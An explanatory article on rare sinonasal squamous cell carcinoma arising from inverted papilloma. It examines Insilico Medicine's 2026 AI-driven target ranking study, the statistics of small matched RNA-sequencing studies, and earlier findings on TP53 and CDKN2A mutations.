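# Insilico Medicine's AI target discovery study in a rare sinonasal cancer

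## The disease and the search for drug targets

An inverted papilloma is a benign growth of the lining of the nose or sinuses that grows inward, into the tissue beneath, and sometimes turns into cancer. The cancer is usually a squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer of the flat cells that cover the lining's surface. Doctors call squamous cell carcinoma of the nasal cavity and sinuses SNSCC ("SN" for sinonasal), or IP-SNSCC if it arose from an inverted papilloma. Insilico Medicine (2026), a biotechnology company that uses artificial intelligence to look for drugs, announced in August that it had ranked possible drug targets for IP-SNSCC in a study with the University of Chicago and Johns Hopkins University.

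Papillomas of this region come in three types (inverted, oncocytic and exophytic). The inverted type is the most common but still rare, with 0.2 to 1.5 new cases per 100,000 people a year, according to Ambrosini-Spaltro, Querzoli and colleagues (2025) in *Risk Factors for Malignant Transformation in Inverted Sinonasal Papilloma*. *Sinonasal inverted papilloma associated with squamous cell carcinoma* reports that the growth typically starts on the side wall of the nasal cavity, and almost always on one side of the face. It can extend into the sinuses and destroy bone. It can also attach to the eye socket and the base of the skull, according to Eide, Welch and colleagues (2022) in *Sinonasal Inverted Papilloma and Squamous Cell Carcinoma*. A patient may notice little more than a nose blocked on one side, a weaker sense of smell or a headache, symptoms that are easy to mistake for a sinus infection.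 Surgeons remove the growth, but it comes back in roughly one patient in seven.

Inverted papilloma is named for the cords of surface cells that fold down into the supporting tissue, as seen under a microscope. Oanca, Paun and colleagues (2026) note in *Epithelial Markers in Sinonasal Inverted Papilloma with Malignant Transformation* that a single surgical specimen can contain benign areas, abnormal areas that are not yet cancer, and invasive cancer. A small biopsy may therefore sample only the benign part. This mix also lets researchers compare benign and cancerous tissue from the same patient.

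### How often a papilloma becomes cancer

Reviews commonly put the rate of malignant transformation, the change of a benign growth into cancer, at about 5 to 15%. Oanca and colleagues give that range, as does *Sinonasal inverted papilloma* (Sbrana, Borges and colleagues, 2019). *Towards a Molecular Classification of Sinonasal Carcinomas* (Taverna, Agaimy and Franchi, 2022) reports 1.9 to 27% across studies. Rates at single hospitals vary even more, and in the 26 studies that Ambrosini-Spaltro and colleagues pooled, the share of papillomas with cancer ranged from 1 in 30 to 20 in 42. Overall, 230 of the 1,271 papillomas in those studies (18.1%) had cancer.

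Much of this spread reflects which patients each study counted. Most of the figures come from referral hospitals, which receive the large, recurrent and suspicious growths, while local surgeons treat simple papillomas. Elliot, Marklund and colleagues (2016), in *Incidence of IP and risk of malignant transformation in the Swedish population*, avoided that problem by using Sweden's national cancer registry. They found 814 people with an inverted papilloma recorded between 1960 and 2010, of whom 11 (1.35%) had a squamous cell carcinoma.

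But the Swedish figure is probably too low. An earlier meta-analysis of more than 2,000 cases found synchronous cancer, which doctors find together with the papilloma, in 7.1% of patients, and metachronous cancer, which appears after surgeons have removed the papilloma, in 3.6%. In Sweden, only 2 of the 11 cancers were synchronous. Elliot and colleagues suspect that pathologists who saw both growths in one specimen sometimes reported only the cancer, so the papilloma never reached the registry. Even without those cases, people with a papilloma had about 143 times as many of these cancers as expected from rates in the general population.

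The number of cancers a study counts also depends on how it defines cancer and how long it follows patients. The Swedish count included cancers that had not yet invaded the tissue below, while Ambrosini-Spaltro and colleagues left such cases out. A study that follows patients for two or three years will miss many later cancers, which appear after 52 months on average and sometimes after 15 years, according to the review *Skull Base Inverted Papilloma*.

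### The cancer with and without a papilloma

SNSCC as a whole is rare, with about 3 cases per million people a year and a five-year survival of about 50%, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *HPV Drives Tumor Development in Rare Nasal Cancers* (2025). *Sinonasal Squamous Cell Carcinoma, a Narrative Reappraisal of the Current Evidence* (Ferrari, Taboni and colleagues, 2021) cites nearly the same incidence, 3.2 per million, from 4,994 cases in a US registry. Among these patients, men outnumbered women by more than two to one, and almost 80% were 55 or older. Five-year survival was 83% if the cancer had not left its original site, 41% if it had reached the lymph nodes and 29% if it had reached distant organs. Many patients learn of the disease late because the sinuses are hollow and a tumour can grow for a long time before it presses on anything.

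Survival looks better in a newer registry study, *Paranasal Sinus Squamous Cell Carcinoma and Adenocarcinoma* (Brame, Hall and colleagues, 2026). It reports a median survival of 203 months, almost 17 years, for 5,276 squamous cancers from 2000 to 2019. This is described as overall survival in the abstract but as cancer-specific survival, which ignores deaths from other causes, in the text. Only cancer-specific survival is plausible, because 60% of the patients had died by the time the data ended. More than half of the tumours also began in the nasal cavity, where the outlook is better than in the maxillary sinus, the large sinus in the cheek.

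Ferrari and colleagues estimate that about 15% of SNSCCs are linked to a papilloma. A country of 340 million people would have roughly 1,000 new cases of SNSCC a year, including about 150 of IP-SNSCC.

It is less clear whether IP-SNSCC behaves differently from SNSCC that arises without a papilloma. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sinonasal Inverted Papilloma–Associated and De Novo Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, compared 68 patients with IP-SNSCC and 166 without a papilloma at one Beijing hospital. They then matched 50 patients with IP-SNSCC to 90 without a papilloma on age, stage, treatment and other traits. Five-year survival was 48% with a papilloma and 53% without. The ratio of death rates was almost exactly 1, but its confidence interval ran from 0.62 to 1.62, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference in either direction. An earlier meta-analysis found that patients without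 a papilloma had about twice the risk of death, but most of the studies it included did not balance the groups.

Cleveland Clinic's *Inverted Papilloma*, a guide for patients, gives a five-year survival of 84% for a cancerous papilloma after surgery and radiation, much higher than the 55% for Beijing patients who had both treatments. Three quarters of all the Beijing patients had stage IV disease, which may explain part of the gap. The biological case for treating IP-SNSCC as a separate disease is stronger, since its typical mutations differ from those of other SNSCC.

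### Smoking and human papillomavirus

Ambrosini-Spaltro and colleagues studied what makes a papilloma more likely to turn malignant. They found enough data on three possible causes: smoking, alcohol and human papillomavirus (HPV), a family of viruses whose "high-risk" types cause most cervical cancers. They pooled the studies using both a fixed-effects model, which assumes that every study measures the same underlying effect, and a random-effects model, which lets the effect vary from study to study. When the studies disagree, a result needs more evidence to be significant in the random-effects model. HPV was a significant risk factor in both models. Smoking was significant in the fixed-effects model (p = 0.002) but not in the random-effects model (p = 0.22). Alcohol was not significant in either model, but only two studies had data on it.

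The smoking result depends heavily on one study, in which all 17 patients with cancer smoked, compared with 39 of the 145 with a benign papilloma. In the other seven studies the difference was much smaller, and in two of them the benign group had the higher share of smokers. Pooling the published counts with a standard fixed-effects formula gives an odds ratio of about 2.1 with the outlying study and 1.2 without it, where 1 would mean no association. Ambrosini-Spaltro and colleagues nevertheless rated the evidence on smoking as moderate and that on HPV as low, because some studies had found that risk rose with the amount smoked. Smoking remains unproven as a cause of the cancer, though advice to stop smoking hardly depends on whether it is one.

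The statistical evidence for HPV is stronger, but its biological role is less clear. All but two of the 19 studies behind the result tested fewer than ten cancers. Laboratories also test for the virus in different ways, and finding its DNA does not prove that it is active. In *Human Papillomavirus Infection and EGFR Exon 20 Insertions in Sinonasal Inverted Papilloma*, Hirakawa, Ikegami and colleagues (2023) detected HPV DNA in 5 of 20 papillomas and 4 of 7 IP-SNSCCs, but an active high-risk infection in only 2 of those 7 cancers. Taverna and colleagues reviewed earlier work and concluded that high-risk HPV is absent from cancers that arise in inverted papillomas. The review *Tumors of the Nose and Paranasal Sinuses* describes one group that examined four such cancers and, in three of them, found the virus in the benign part but not in the malignant part. The virus may start the process that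 leads to cancer and then disappear, or it may play no part in it.

For SNSCC in general, there is better evidence that HPV can cause the disease. Zamuner, Gunti and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Molecular patterns and mechanisms of tumorigenesis* that if the virus drives these tumours, their DNA should show the same kinds of damage as other HPV cancers, and they found that it did. This finding applies to the roughly 25% of SNSCCs linked to HPV and does not show what happens inside a papilloma.

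### Drivers, targets and drugs

Cancer cells pick up many DNA changes over their lifetime, and most do nothing. For each change they find in a tumour, researchers therefore have to ask whether it is a driver mutation, which helps the tumour grow, or a passenger, which does not.

Imatinib, sold as Gleevec or Glivec, is the classic example of a drug whose development started from a driver mutation. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, the driver mutation occurs when two chromosomes exchange pieces and fuse two genes called BCR and ABL. The fused gene produces an enzyme that is always active and makes white blood cells keep multiplying. This enzyme is the drug's target, meaning a gene or protein that a drug could act on to treat the disease.

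Some driver mutations don't provide a drug target because they destroy a protein that normally restrains growth, which leaves a drug nothing to block. A protein with no mutation may still be a good target if the tumour depends on it.

Druggability is how feasible it is to make a safe drug that acts on a given target. The BCR-ABL enzyme has a pocket where it binds its fuel, and a small molecule can block that pocket. Hundreds of other human enzymes have similar pockets, so chemists needed a molecule that would block BCR-ABL's without blocking most of the others. Some proteins have no obvious pocket, which is why chemists failed for about three decades to make a drug against KRAS, one of the most frequently mutated proteins in human cancer.

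Validation is experimental or clinical evidence that acting on the target changes the disease. In the case of BCR-ABL, researchers put the fused gene into the bone marrow of mice in 1990, and the mice developed a similar leukaemia. Later, imatinib killed cells that carried the fusion and largely spared those that did not. In the first human trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients on an adequate dose. Some patients with advanced disease relapsed, and their leukaemia cells often had new mutations that stopped imatinib from binding to the enzyme, which is strong evidence that the drug had worked by acting on that enzyme.

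Repurposing means using a drug approved for one disease to treat another. US regulators approved imatinib for leukaemia in 2001 and for gastrointestinal stromal tumours, a rare cancer of the gut wall, in 2002. The second use worked because imatinib also blocks KIT, an enzyme that drives most of these tumours.

### What the three kinds of sequencing measure

Insilico Medicine lists three kinds of sequencing in its announcement, and each gives a different view of a tumour.

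Whole-exome sequencing reads the parts of the DNA that code for proteins, between 1 and 2% of the total. Researchers compare the tumour's sequence with that of the same patient's normal tissue to identify the changes that the tumour acquired. Without the normal sample, harmless inherited variants can be mistaken for tumour mutations. Zamuner and colleagues had no normal sample for 12 of their 19 tumours without HPV, so they filtered the results against a panel of other people's normal genomes. Exome sequencing also misses much of the change outside the coding regions. It could easily overlook the BCR-ABL fusion, because the chromosomes usually break in non-coding DNA.

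RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is. A cell copies a gene into RNA before making the protein, so researchers collect the RNA, read it in fragments and count the fragments from each gene. The counts show which genes are more or less active in a cancer than in benign tissue, but not why. A gene may be more active because it drives the cancer, because it responds to the cancer, or because the sample contained more immune cells. Most drugs act on proteins, and RNA levels are only a rough guide to protein levels.

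Mitochondrial DNA sequencing reads the separate genome of the mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy. This genome has 37 genes, and a cell can hold hundreds or thousands of copies of it. A mutation may be present in a few copies or in nearly all of them, so researchers need to measure the fraction of copies that carry it. Such mutations can point to a change in how a tumour produces energy, though many have no effect.

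### From a ranked gene to an approved drug

None of these measurements involves acting on a gene and observing the effect on the tumour. A ranking built on them is a list of proposed experiments, and it belongs in the first row of the table.

| Stage | What researchers do | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Target discovery | Compare diseased and healthy tissue and rank genes | A gene is worth testing |
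| Laboratory validation | Switch the gene off, or block its protein, in tumour cells and animals | The tumour depends on the target, at least in the laboratory |
| Drug design | Screen compounds, then adjust the best ones for strength, selectivity and uptake | A molecule hits the target and lasts long enough in the body |
| Safety studies | Give the compound to animals at rising doses | A first human dose is reasonably safe |
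| Phase 1 trial | Treat a few dozen people | Patients tolerate a certain dose |
| Phase 2 trial | Treat dozens to a few hundred people with the disease | Tumours shrink or stop growing in some patients |
| Phase 3 trial | Compare the drug with standard treatment, usually in hundreds of people or more | Patients do better with the drug |
| Regulatory review | Submit all the evidence to a regulator | The benefits outweigh the risks for a defined group of patients |

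Drugs don't always complete every trial phase before approval. US regulators approved imatinib on phase 2 results, and for rare cancers they sometimes accept small trials without a comparison group. But the whole process commonly takes more than ten years, and most candidates fail. Imatinib's approval came in 2001, 41 years after Peter Nowell and David Hungerford described the abnormal chromosome. The trade association BIO estimated from success rates between 2011 and 2020 that about 5% of cancer drugs that enter phase 1 are eventually approved. That figure leaves out targets that never led to a drug worth testing in people.

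Researchers who repurpose an existing drug can skip the drug design, and they can skip much of the safety work because doctors already know the drug's usual dose and side effects. They still have to show that the new cancer depends on the drug's target and that patients who take the drug do better. For IP-SNSCC, they would have to find those patients among perhaps 150 new cases a year in a country the size of the United States.

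## What the 2026 study did and what its design can show

*npj Precision Oncology* published the study on 10 July 2026, according to the University of Chicago faculty profile of co-author Evgeny G. Izumchenko. Insilico, which owns the ranking software, announced the study on 4 August, and the methods and results described below come from that announcement. Insilico's founder and chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, is also a co-corresponding author, one of the people who answer questions about the paper.

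### What Insilico reported

The researchers used matched samples: normal tissue, benign papilloma and invasive cancer from the same patient. They sequenced the coding DNA, the RNA and the mitochondrial DNA and compared the tissues. Insilico Medicine reports that no single mutation dominated. Instead, four broad kinds of change accompanied the step from papilloma to invasive cancer:

- **Cell cycle:** the controls that determine when a cell copies its DNA and divides.
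- **Extracellular matrix:** the mesh of proteins that surrounds and supports cells, which a carcinoma has to break through to invade.
- **Immune signalling:** the molecules with which cells attract, activate or quieten immune cells.
- **Metabolism:** the way cells obtain energy and building material.

Insilico describes these changes as a coordinated cascade. In a cascade, each change sets off the next, which a comparison of tissues alone can't establish. The company also doesn't report which type of sequencing revealed which change. For example, it lists mitochondrial DNA sequencing among the methods but mentions no mitochondrial mutation, and the metabolic change could just as well have been found in the RNA data.

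PandaOmics then ranked genes by combining the RNA data with information on pathways, protein interactions, genetics and druggability. Insilico divides the resulting targets into two lists. It calls one "clinically actionable" because US regulators have already approved inhibitors of these proteins, which researchers might test for repurposing. The other contains novel targets, which would need a drug discovery programme. Insilico doesn't report that anyone has tested the approved drugs in patients with IP-SNSCC or on cells from their tumours.

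The company also calls the study the first comprehensive molecular characterisation of IP-SNSCC. However, *Comparative transcriptome analysis of sinonasal inverted papilloma and associated squamous cell carcinoma*, from an earlier group, reports RNA sequencing from 37 patients with growths ranging from papilloma to invasive cancer.

### What the announcement leaves out

Insilico doesn't say how many patients took part or how many of them supplied all three tissues. The total is the most important missing figure because it determines how far chance could explain the results. Other studies of this disease have had to rely on small groups. *Targeted gene expression profiling of inverted papilloma*, for instance, covered six papillomas without abnormal cells, five with early cancer that had not yet invaded surrounding tissue, and 13 carcinomas. We can't infer Insilico's patient count from those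 numbers, but the company itself presents its study as an answer to the problem of small patient populations.

The company names no target on either list and gives no ranks. Outside researchers who have only the announcement therefore can't check whether a proposed protein is active in their own tumour samples, or whether someone has already tried the matching drug in a related cancer. The company also gives no effect sizes, so a gene in the "cell-cycle regulation" category could be 20 times as active in the cancer as in the papilloma, or only 1.3 times as active.

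Insilico describes no laboratory test of any target and acknowledges that the targets still need experimental and clinical validation. Its press release also names none of the targets, although it could have listed a few in one line. The journal article may well include some of the missing details, since companies rarely put full results in a press release.

Press coverage hasn't filled the gaps. The day after the announcement, ecancer's *Research demonstrates AI-powered target discovery for rare sinonasal cancer* (2026) repeated it almost word for word and named Insilico as the source. As of early December 2026, no researcher outside the study appears to have commented on it publicly. Peer reviewers examined the paper before publication, but peer review doesn't include repeating the experiments or testing the targets.

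The two universities also don't provide an outside check on the software. Izumchenko, who worked at Johns Hopkins before moving to Chicago, has written more than a dozen papers with Zhavoronkov since 2021, according to the publication list in the University of Chicago's *Evgeny Izumchenko*. At least two of them used PandaOmics to look for targets, one in the nerve disease ALS and one in diseases of ageing. Long collaborations like this are normal in research, and they give a software company access to patients, tissue and clinical knowledge that it lacks.

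### Why samples from the same patient help

Gene activity varies greatly between people because of age, sex, ancestry, smoking, medicines and other factors. If researchers compared papillomas from one group of patients with cancers from another, they could mistake these differences for effects of the cancer. With matched samples, each patient serves as their own control.

In an invented example, RNA sequencing counts 100 copies of a gene in the first patient's papilloma and 200 in the cancer. The counts are 400 and 800 in a second patient, and 1,000 and 2,000 in a third. The gene's activity doubles in every patient. But comparing the papillomas as a group with the cancers as a group would show nothing convincing, even though the averages are 500 and 1,000, because the counts vary so much between patients.

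The gain from matched samples depends on how strongly a gene's activity is correlated between a patient's two tissues. If the activity has variance σ² in each tissue and the correlation is ρ, the difference between the two samples has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), compared with 2σ² for samples from two unrelated people. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the variance, which improves precision about as much as doubling the number of patients in each group. This is a strong reason to prefer matched samples in a disease this rare.

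In the DNA analysis, matching also lets researchers filter out inherited variants and put the cancer's mutations in a rough order. A mutation found in both the papilloma and the cancer probably arose early, in a cell from which both descend, while one found only in the cancer probably arose later. If the two growths share no mutations, the cancer may not have come from that papilloma, even though it lies next to it.

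But every papilloma in a fully matched set comes from a patient who already has cancer. To learn which papillomas are dangerous, researchers would also need some that stayed benign for many years, and Insilico mentions no such group. The neighbouring tissue may also be somewhat atypical, because a papilloma beside a cancer may already contain abnormal areas, and the "normal" lining has been exposed to the same smoke and chronic inflammation.

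Pairing also can't correct for differences that run in the same direction in every patient, such as a difference in the mix of cells. A piece of tumour contains immune cells, blood vessels and fibroblasts, the cells that make most of the extracellular matrix. If immune cells make up 10% of each papilloma sample and 30% of each cancer sample, a gene that is active only in immune cells will appear three times as active in the cancer, even if no cell has changed its behaviour. A shift in the cell mix could produce two of the four reported changes, those in the matrix and in immune signalling. Single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures cells one at a time, can distinguish such a shift from a change within the cells. Izumchenko's profile at the University of Chicago lists a June 2026 preprint that applied this method to IP-SNSCC.

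### Cause and consequence

Even a real change inside the cancer cells may be a result of the cancer rather than its cause. Cells that divide quickly need more of the proteins that copy DNA, so the genes for those proteins are more active in almost any fast-growing tissue, whatever made it grow.

Outside cancer, researchers have tried to measure how often differences in gene activity cause disease rather than result from it. In *Differentially expressed genes reflect disease-induced rather than disease-causing changes in the transcriptome*, Porcu, Sadler and colleagues (2021) used Mendelian randomisation, which treats inherited DNA variants, fixed at conception, as a natural experiment. If variants that raise body mass are also associated with higher activity of a gene, and only because they raise body mass, then body mass affects that gene's activity. Variants that directly alter the gene's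 activity can be used to test whether that activity affects body mass.

Porcu and colleagues examined genes whose activity in blood was correlated with body mass index. They attributed 17% of the correlation to the effect of body mass on gene activity and 83% to confounders, other factors that influence both. The effect of the genes on body mass was indistinguishable from zero. For triglycerides, a type of blood fat, they attributed 10% of the correlation to the effect of the fat on gene activity, 90% to confounders, and almost none to the effect of the genes on the fat.

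These percentages don't apply to IP-SNSCC. Porcu and colleagues studied blood and inherited variants, whereas tumours acquire new mutations, some of which drive growth by raising a gene's activity. The causal share may well be larger in a tumour, but comparing RNA levels can't identify which genes are causal.

A gene can be a useful target even if it didn't start the cancer. Tumours can come to depend on proteins that became more active only because of other changes, and blocking such a protein could harm the tumour. Only laboratory validation can show which of these proteins a tumour depends on.

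### How chance alone produces candidates

The number of patients matters so much because researchers test many genes at once. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not come from the study.

Suppose researchers measure 20,000 genes in matched papilloma and cancer samples from six patients. If a gene's activity hasn't really changed, random variation is equally likely to make it look slightly higher or slightly lower in each patient's cancer. The chance that it looks higher in all six is (1/2)⁶, or 1/64, and the chance that it looks lower in all six is the same, so the chance of either is 1/32. Even if none of the 20,000 genes had really changed, about 625 would appear to change in the same direction in all six patients.

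| Matched pairs | Chance that an unchanged gene moves the same way in all of them | Expected number among 20,000 unchanged genes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 5,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 32 | 625 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 39 |
| 15 | 1 in 16,384 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | 0.04 |

This way of counting directions is called the sign test. The Bonferroni correction, a common guard against false positives, divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For 20,000 genes, the threshold becomes 0.0000025, or 1 in 400,000. With 19 pairs, no gene can meet it even if all the pairs agree, because the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 262,144. With 20 pairs, a gene can meet it only if it changes in the same direction in every patient.

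The Bonferroni correction is strict because it is designed to avoid even one false positive on the whole list. Most RNA studies instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the genes they report, and commonly accept 5%. That standard is sensible for a list of candidates, but with six pairs, no gene could pass the sign test under it unless at least 12,500 of the 20,000 genes each changed in a consistent direction across all six patients.

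Researchers could ignore the corrections and keep every consistent gene. If 1,000 genes really changed, all consistently, the list would also contain about 594 of the 19,000 unchanged genes, so 37% of it would be wrong. Many of the wrong entries would look plausible because, with thousands of published papers on cancer genes, it is seldom hard to find a reason why a given gene might matter.

### Borrowing information across genes

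Real studies don't use the sign test, because it ignores the size of each change. A t-test divides a gene's average change by a measure of how much the change varies between patients. With few patients, the estimate of that variation is unreliable. Some genes will happen to show nearly the same change in all six patients, so even a small average change will look highly significant. *Python for gene expression* notes that with two or three samples per group and 20,000 genes, an ordinary t-test has little chance of success after correction for multiple testing.

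The standard remedy makes use of the other genes. Ritchie, Phipson and colleagues (2015), in *limma powers differential expression analyses for RNA-sequencing and microarray studies*, describe how their widely used software, limma, treats a gene's variance as a compromise between the gene's own estimate and the level typical of all genes. In its simplest form the compromise is a weighted average:

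adjusted variance = (d₀s₀² + ds²) / (d₀ + d)

Here s² is the gene's own variance and s₀² is the typical variance. The weight d is the gene's own degrees of freedom, which for matched pairs is the number of pairs minus one. The software estimates d₀ from the data, and d₀ is larger when genes have similar variances.

With six pairs, d is 5. Suppose d₀ is also 5, the typical variance is 0.20, and one gene has a variance of only 0.04. Its adjusted variance is 0.12, so its test statistic shrinks by a factor of about 1.7, and a gene whose variance was low only by chance ranks lower. The procedure also makes real changes easier to detect, because the test now has ten degrees of freedom instead of five. To pass the Bonferroni threshold for 20,000 genes, a t-statistic must reach about 24 with five degrees of freedom but only about 9.5 with ten.

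The two other leading packages for RNA counts, edgeR and DESeq2, share information between genes in a similar way. This sharing lets a study with six patients produce a usable list of genes. But the shared information only concerns how much genes vary. It can't show what change a seventh patient would have had, and if the six patients are unusual, the results will be too. The same limit applies to Insilico's claim that AI bypasses the small-data bottleneck, because software can add what researchers know from other diseases but can't add observations of this one.

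### How well small studies replicate

Researchers can measure how much this matters in practice by drawing small groups of patients from large data sets. Degen and Medo (2025), in *Replicability of bulk RNA-Seq differential expression and enrichment analysis results*, did so with 18 data sets, eight of which compared matched normal and tumour tissue. They drew 100 random groups from each data set at each of ten sizes, from 3 to 15 samples per condition, which gave 18,000 simulated studies. They analysed each one as if it were a real study and compared the results with one another and with the result from the full data set.

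Small studies agreed poorly on which genes had changed. With three samples per condition, the overlap between two lists was below 0.5 in every data set except one of yeast cells. (Overlap is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists of 150 genes that share 100 score 0.5.) The main reason was that, in every data set except the yeast one, studies with fewer than seven samples found less than half of the genes that had really changed.

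In seven of the eight comparisons of normal and tumour tissue, more than 90% of the genes reported by studies with more than five pairs were correct. This is much better than the sign test would suggest, partly because Degen and Medo counted only genes with clear evidence of at least a twofold change. *High heterogeneity undermines generalization of differential expression results in RNA-Seq analysis* is more pessimistic, concluding that even large samples yield many irreproducible genes, and recommends at least ten samples where possible. Both analyses support the view that a gene's absence from a small study's list is very weak evidence that its expression is unchanged, but they differ on how reliable the listed genes are.

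The reliability of the IP-SNSCC results may depend on which tissues the researchers compared. Normal tissue and cancer differ greatly, so the strongest differences stand out even in a handful of patients. A papilloma and the cancer that arises from it are both growths of the same lining and may have much in common. The worst results in Degen and Medo's study came from comparing two similar types of breast cancer, in which few genes really differed and many others passed the threshold by chance. Those samples came from different patients, so matched pairs should give better results, but comparing papilloma with cancer is still harder than comparing normal tissue with cancer.

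In a small study, chance also tends to inflate the size of the reported changes, because a gene is more likely to make the list if random variation exaggerated its change. This affects the top-ranked genes most, and researchers choose their targets from among them.

Angelakis (2026), in *REDE*, shows how unstable the top of a gene ranking can be when the data come from separate groups of patients. The study used nine sets of matched tumour and non-tumour samples, three each for pancreatic, breast and lung cancer, with 441 patients in total. The measurements came from microarrays, an older technology than RNA sequencing. For each cancer, Angelakis ranked the genes in one set and checked the ranking against the other two. Between 0 and 28% of the top 25 genes were also in the top 25 of another set. For pancreatic cancer, the overlap was zero in both comparisons. The overlap was this low even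 though the first pancreatic set had 36 patients and the first breast set had 148, which would be very large for a study of IP-SNSCC.

The direction of change was more consistent, agreeing in 86 to 99% of cases when a gene was significant in two sets for the same cancer. Of the genes that changed at least twofold in the first set, 50 to 84% were confirmed in both of the others, compared with 16 to 40% of all significant genes. A target that had changed strongly in IP-SNSCC would therefore deserve more confidence than one that had changed slightly, which is why the missing effect sizes matter.

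PandaOmics ranks genes using outside information as well as the new RNA data, so its list may be more stable than these. But the more it relies on outside information, the less the ranking reflects what is particular to this cancer.

The four broad changes that Insilico reports are probably more reliable than any single gene. Angelakis found that 52 to 89% of the gene groups that changed in the first of three sets for a cancer also changed in the same direction in the other two. But Degen and Medo found that in a typical study with 15 samples, 75% of the reported gene groups were correct, compared with 95% of the individual genes. The two studies used different collections of gene groups, and Angelakis's was a short one designed to reduce overlap, which makes agreement easier.

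Changes in the cell cycle and in metabolism can be reliable but uninformative, because researchers would expect them in almost any cancer. Gene groups linked to cell division were more active in the tumours of all nine of Angelakis's sets, and genes for breaking down sugar tended to be more active in eight. Immune signalling varied more. The response to interferons, proteins that alert the immune system, was stronger in the pancreatic and breast tumours and weaker in the lung tumours. Insilico reports only that immune signalling was disrupted in IP-SNSCC, not whether it was stronger or weaker, so doctors can't tell whether a treatment should strengthen the signals or block them.

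## What earlier tumour sequencing found

Researchers had spent about a decade sequencing inverted papillomas and the cancers that arise from them when Insilico announced its study. Their results show how much of what the company reports was already known.

### TP53 and CDKN2A

The earlier DNA study most like Insilico's comes from South Korea. In *Assessment of TP53 and CDKN2A status as predictive markers of malignant transformation*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared 14 IP-SNSCC patients with six patients whose papillomas had not turned malignant. Two pathologists marked the areas of normal lining, papilloma, dysplasia (abnormal tissue that isn't yet cancer) and invasive cancer on each patient's slides, and the team sequenced the exome of each area separately. Few patients had every kind of tissue. Six had usable samples of both papilloma and cancer, and seven had usable samples of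 both dysplasia and cancer.

TP53 had mutations in 6 of the 14 carcinomas (43%), more than any other gene. CDKN2A and TTN came next, with 5 each (36%). The TTN mutations probably don't matter, because TTN encodes titin, the largest human protein, and random mutations often occur in such a long gene. None of the six papillomas from patients without cancer had a mutation in TP53 or CDKN2A.

Both genes are tumour suppressors, meaning their proteins restrain growth. TP53 encodes p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage by stopping the cell from dividing or by making it destroy itself. CDKN2A encodes p16, which acts earlier, when a cell is preparing to divide. At that stage, the enzymes CDK4 and CDK6 switch off RB, a protein that otherwise stops the cell from copying its DNA. The p16 protein blocks these enzymes. Without p16, they switch RB off too easily, and the cell keeps dividing. CDKN2A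 also encodes a protein that protects p53 from destruction, so a cell that loses the whole gene loses some of its p53 as well.

Neither gene offers a direct drug target, but the loss of p16 leaves CDK4 and CDK6 overactive, and approved cancer drugs block both enzymes.

Kwon and colleagues also counted the protein-altering mutations per megabase (million letters of DNA) in each tissue. The average was 0.3 in papillomas from patients without cancer, 0.64 in papillomas beside a cancer, 1.11 in dysplasia and 1.25 in carcinomas. In an exome of about 40 million letters, that would be roughly 12, 26, 44 and 50 mutations. These numbers are low for a cancer, and the highest count in any sample was 2.66 per megabase. Most of the increase came before the invasive stage, although the averages cover partly different patients.

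An American group found damage to the two suppressor genes much more often. Brown, Plouffe and colleagues (2021), in *TP53 Mutations and CDKN2A Mutations/Deletions are Highly Recurrent Molecular Alterations*, examined 133 cancer genes in 29 carcinomas linked to papillomas, most of them inverted. TP53 was mutated in 22 tumours (76%), and CDKN2A was mutated or deleted in 21 (72%). All but one of the tumours had damage to at least one of the two genes.

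Most of the gap between 36% and 72% for CDKN2A probably comes from the method. Brown and colleagues also looked for deletions of the whole gene and found that 10 of their tumours had lost both copies, whereas the Korean count included only small mutations. Kwon and colleagues also stained the tissue for the p16 protein, which was completely absent from 9 of the 14 carcinomas. Only 4 of those 9 had a CDKN2A mutation. Counting every carcinoma with either a mutation or a complete loss of p16 raises the Korean total to 10 of 14, or 71%. Cells can lose p16 in other ways, such as chemical silencing of the gene, so deletions may not explain all of these cases. The difference in TP53 mutations remains unexplained.

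### When the mutations arise

The timing of these mutations matters to patients. If a papilloma acquires them while it still looks benign, a laboratory could detect them in a biopsy and warn the surgeon. If they arise only in the cancer, a biopsy that doesn't sample the cancer won't detect them.

Brown and colleagues examined papilloma tissue from 11 of their patients with carcinoma and found no change in TP53 or CDKN2A in any of the papillomas. They concluded that damage to the two genes occurs early in the progression from papilloma to cancer.

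Yasukawa, Kano and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite in *Genetic mutation analysis of the malignant transformation of sinonasal inverted papilloma* (2018). They examined 26 genes, but not CDKN2A, in 29 patients at a hospital in Hokkaido, Japan. TP53 was altered in 70% of papillomas from patients with neither dysplasia nor cancer, in 75% of dysplastic tissue and in 91% of carcinomas. In the five patients who had both a papilloma and a cancer, 26 of the 29 altered genes (counted separately for each patient) were altered in both tissues.

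The Japanese result for TP53 is probably wrong, because Yasukawa and colleagues describe no comparison with normal tissue. Without one, an inherited variant looks the same as a mutation that the papilloma passed on to the cancer. Their most frequent TP53 change is at the position of a well-known inherited variant, which alters the 72nd amino acid of p53 and is common in healthy people. The change also appeared at similar rates in papillomas (30%), dysplasias (25%) and carcinomas (27%), as expected of an inherited variant.

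The same problem may affect their main proposal, that KRAS mutations predict malignancy. They found KRAS changes in 10% of patients with only a papilloma and in more than 70% of those with dysplasia or cancer. But as they acknowledge, the Michigan group that includes Brown had found no KRAS mutations in inverted papillomas or in the cancers that arose from them. Kwon and colleagues also did not list KRAS among the genes they found mutated in at least two carcinomas.

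Kwon and colleagues did sequence normal tissue, and their result falls between the other two. They report that in three of their six pairs, the papilloma already had the same TP53 or CDKN2A mutation as the cancer. For one of the three, however, their patient-by-patient results show a deletion of DNA letters in the papilloma's CDKN2A gene and a single swapped letter in the cancer's. These are different mutations, so only two of the six pairs shared the same one.

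That detail affects how seriously the Korean and American results conflict. If papillomas at the two hospitals had the same mutation rate, a split as uneven as 3 of 6 against 0 of 11 would occur by chance about 3% of the time. For 2 of 6 against 0 of 11, the figure is about 11%, which is weak evidence that the rates differ.

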